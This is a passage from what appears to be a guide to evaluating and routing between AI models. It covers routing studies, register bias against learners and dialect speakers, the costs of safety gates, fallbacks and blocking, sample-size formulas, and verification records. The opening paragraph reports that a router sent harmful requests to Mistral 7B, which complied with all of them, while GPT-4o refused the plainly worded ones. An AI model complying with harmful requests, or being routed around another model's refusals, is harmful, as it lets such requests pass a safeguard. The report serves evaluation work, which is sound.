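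The same router sent most harmful requests to Mistral 7B, which complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused the plainly worded ones. Two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock did better on easy code. The one for Anthropic's models sent only 7% of the easy programming problems to the stronger model, but it also sent that model 64% of the simple sums. These figures only partly support Kassem and colleagues' conclusion that commercial routers share the limitations of the open ones.

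*Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could sort each request into one of six task types, so that a lookup table could then pick the model to answer it. The test required 85% accuracy and a response within two seconds for 95% of requests. The best small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, was fast enough but only 78% to 79% accurate. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 83%, still below the requirement, and was too slow.

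The accuracy figures rest on only 60 different requests, so the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V3 runs from about 73% to 93%, and its true accuracy may well exceed the required level. In the first of the two studies, Qwen's confidence scores were 100% for all 60 of its labels, 13 of which were wrong. Johnson and Lee did not run the models that the labels would have selected, so the labels' effect on the final answers is unknown. Mislabelling a simple request as complex wastes a little money, while the opposite mistake may produce a bad answer.

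Routing rules based on text length can send some groups of users to weaker models more often than others. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) built a router that sends shorter texts to weaker models and tested it on 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. The learner's version went to a weaker model than the correction in 1,272 pairs and to a stronger one in 474. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter. Questions rewritten in African American English and Indian English also went to weaker models more often. Other measures of complexity, such as reading level, showed no consistent effect.

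Routing had no significant effect on answer quality. Accuracy on the questions in African American English was 43.0% with the models the router chose for them and 42.3% with the models it chose for the same questions in standard English. The models' own bias mattered much more. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. Koul's questions were short and similar in length, so routing could still do harm where lengths vary more. An operator can check for this by running both versions of each request through the router and grading the answers.

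### A decision worked in numbers

Recognising a task's broad subject seems to bring most of the benefit of routing, so a buyer can get much of that benefit by comparing two or three candidate models on each main topic. Suppose that on one topic Model A has the same rates as the invented benchmark used earlier to compare scoring rules: it succeeds on 90% of unflagged tasks, 40% of tasks are flagged, and 70% of flagged tasks succeed after a fallback. Its blended score is 82%. A rival without a gate succeeds on 85% of the same tasks, so it scores three points higher, even though Model A is better when it answers the task itself.

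The choice of model can depend on how much wrong and missing answers cost. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which a wrong answer costs $20 and a missing answer costs $5 because a person then does the task. The models are equally fast and cheap, and the rival does equally well on flagged and unflagged tasks.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
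| A with its own fallback | 82% | 18% | 0% | $3.60 |
| A with flagged tasks blocked | 54% | 6% | 40% | $3.20 |
| Rival for everything | 85% | 15% | 0% | $3.00 |
| A, with the rival for flagged tasks | 88% | 12% | 0% | $2.40 |

Blocking costs less than the fallback here even though it has by far the lowest success rate, so a buyer who looked only at success rates would choose the wrong setting. Each flagged task costs $5 when the gate blocks it. Sending it to the fallback costs an average of $6, because the fallback gets 30% of tasks wrong and each error costs $20.

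The simplest policy is to use both models, letting A's gate block flagged requests and resending those to the rival. This works better than sending everything to the rival if A outperforms it on unflagged tasks, so the developer needs the rival's score on those tasks separately. The provider's terms and the sensitivity of the data must also allow requests to be resent.

The choice between A with its fallback and the rival depends most on the flag rate. A's success rate with the fallback is 0.90 − 0.20f, where f is the share of tasks flagged, so it beats the rival's 85% if f is below 25%. If an update cut the flag rate from 40% to 20%, A's success rate would rise from 82% to 86%, overtaking the rival's even though neither model had changed.

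### How many tasks a comparison takes

A buyer who tests the two models on separate sets of tasks can calculate the number needed from

tasks per model = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] ÷ (p − r)²

Here p and r are the two success rates, and the factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm when the models are equal, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. Distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 75% takes about 1,090 tasks per model.

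Giving both models the same tasks is more efficient, just as it is when retesting one model. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest detectable difference, which rearranges to

shared tasks = 7.85 × s ÷ (p − r)²

where s is the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds. If that share is 15%, telling 80% from 75% takes about 470 shared tasks. That is 940 runs in total, compared with 2,180 for separate sets.

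The buyer does not know s in advance but can estimate it with a pilot. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how clinical researchers re-estimate the rate of disagreement partway through a trial without looking at which treatment is ahead. Someone testing an AI model could run 100 tasks, count the disagreements, and use that count to set the total number of tasks before comparing the scores.

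Confirming a difference as small as the three-point gap between A and the rival would take about 2,400 tasks per model, or 1,300 shared tasks if the models disagree on 15% of them. If the success rates are already well known, the buyer can instead measure the flag rate. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from the break-even rate of 25% takes only about 70 requests, and nobody has to grade the answers.

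Repeating each question also helps a test detect smaller differences, but the number of questions limits the gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which a 198-question test can detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points with ten.

Several wordings of one question do not count as separate questions, because their results tend to agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions to estimate the margin of error. It cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a test needs four times as many tasks as the buyer calculated.

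Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are about equally good. A buyer who wants to switch to a cheaper model might get that result only because the test was small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test, in which the tester first sets the largest acceptable difference and then checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of five points either way and disagreement on 15% of tasks, this takes about 515 shared tasks if the models are in fact equal.

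Seeing no blocks in a small test is weak evidence that blocks are rare. If the true block rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no blocks in 60 requests is still about 5%, so that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 requests with no blocks. The requests have to be different from one another and typical of the buyer's work.

### Keeping a verification record

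A buyer can't run 470 tasks for every combination of topic, access tier and product, but it can record which combinations it has tested and how thoroughly. The table shows an invented entry for Model A and the changes that should prompt a retest.

| Field | Example entry | Retest when |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a laboratory report and list abnormal values | Staff start using the model for another kind of task |
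| Topic | Clinical chemistry | The mix of topics changes |
| Access tier | General public | The account gains or loses an exemption |
| Surface | API with the provider's fallback | The team changes the host, product or fallback setting |
| Wording | Requests copied from staff messages | A new group of users or another language arrives |
| Date and version | December 1, 2026, with the model names the API returned | The provider changes the model, gate or fallback |
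| Result | 98 of 120 correct: 65 of 72 unflagged and 33 of 48 flagged | Results in use fall outside the expected range |

The 95% interval for this result runs from 75% to 89%. The buyer can therefore reject the model if the work requires 95%, but the interval is too wide to choose between A and the 85% rival. If the buyer keeps the flagged and unflagged results separate, they can estimate the effect of a new flag rate without repeating the whole test.

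Some entries will rest on very few tasks. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, has a useful rule for them. Its software labels any result with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts "insufficient sample" and gives only an interval. Results for single subject areas, with 30 to 40 pairs each, also get an interval but no significance test. *PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark in 12 languages, does not rank systems by language because it has only about 26 items per language. With so few items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to differ by 34 points for a test at the 1% level to reliably detect the difference.

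When an entry has little data, the buyer can adjust the topic score towards the overall score, as described earlier. The buyer can then save new tests for topics where errors would have serious consequences and the candidates have similar scores.

Some triggers for retesting can run automatically. If a gate normally flags 5% of requests, a week with 200 requests should produce about ten flags, with a standard deviation of about three. Twenty flags in a week would justify a retest. The router also needs checking whenever the buyer adds or removes a candidate model. Lu and colleagues treat a changed set of models as a new case because their results on one benchmark depended on whether OpenAI's models were included.

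### When a public score is enough

A test is worth running only if it costs less than the mistake it might prevent. Suppose a company handles 1,000 tasks a month and doesn't know whether Model A or its rival is better by three percentage points. Choosing the wrong one would cause about 30 extra errors a month, which would cost $30 at $1 per error. Confirming the difference would require running both models on 1,300 tasks, or 2,600 runs in total. At $0.70 per run, roughly what Fable 5 cost per task on the IB² business test, that comes to about $1,800. The test would take five years to pay for itself, and both models would be obsolete by then, so the company should use the public score.

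If each error costs $20, the wrong choice loses $600 a month, and the test could pay for itself in about three months. This is the best case, because the test may only confirm the choice the company would have made anyway, and grading adds to the cost.

A public score is also enough when the gap between models is large. It takes only about 29 tasks per model to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 60% one, so an ordinary benchmark is sufficient if its tasks resemble the buyer's. Adjacent leaderboard ranks are much weaker evidence of a difference. In one public comparison that *evalci* (2026) re-analysed, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

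Even a large gap applies only to a buyer whose system matches the one tested, as shown by Fable 5's blended and strict scores on GPQA Diamond, which differ by about 38 points.
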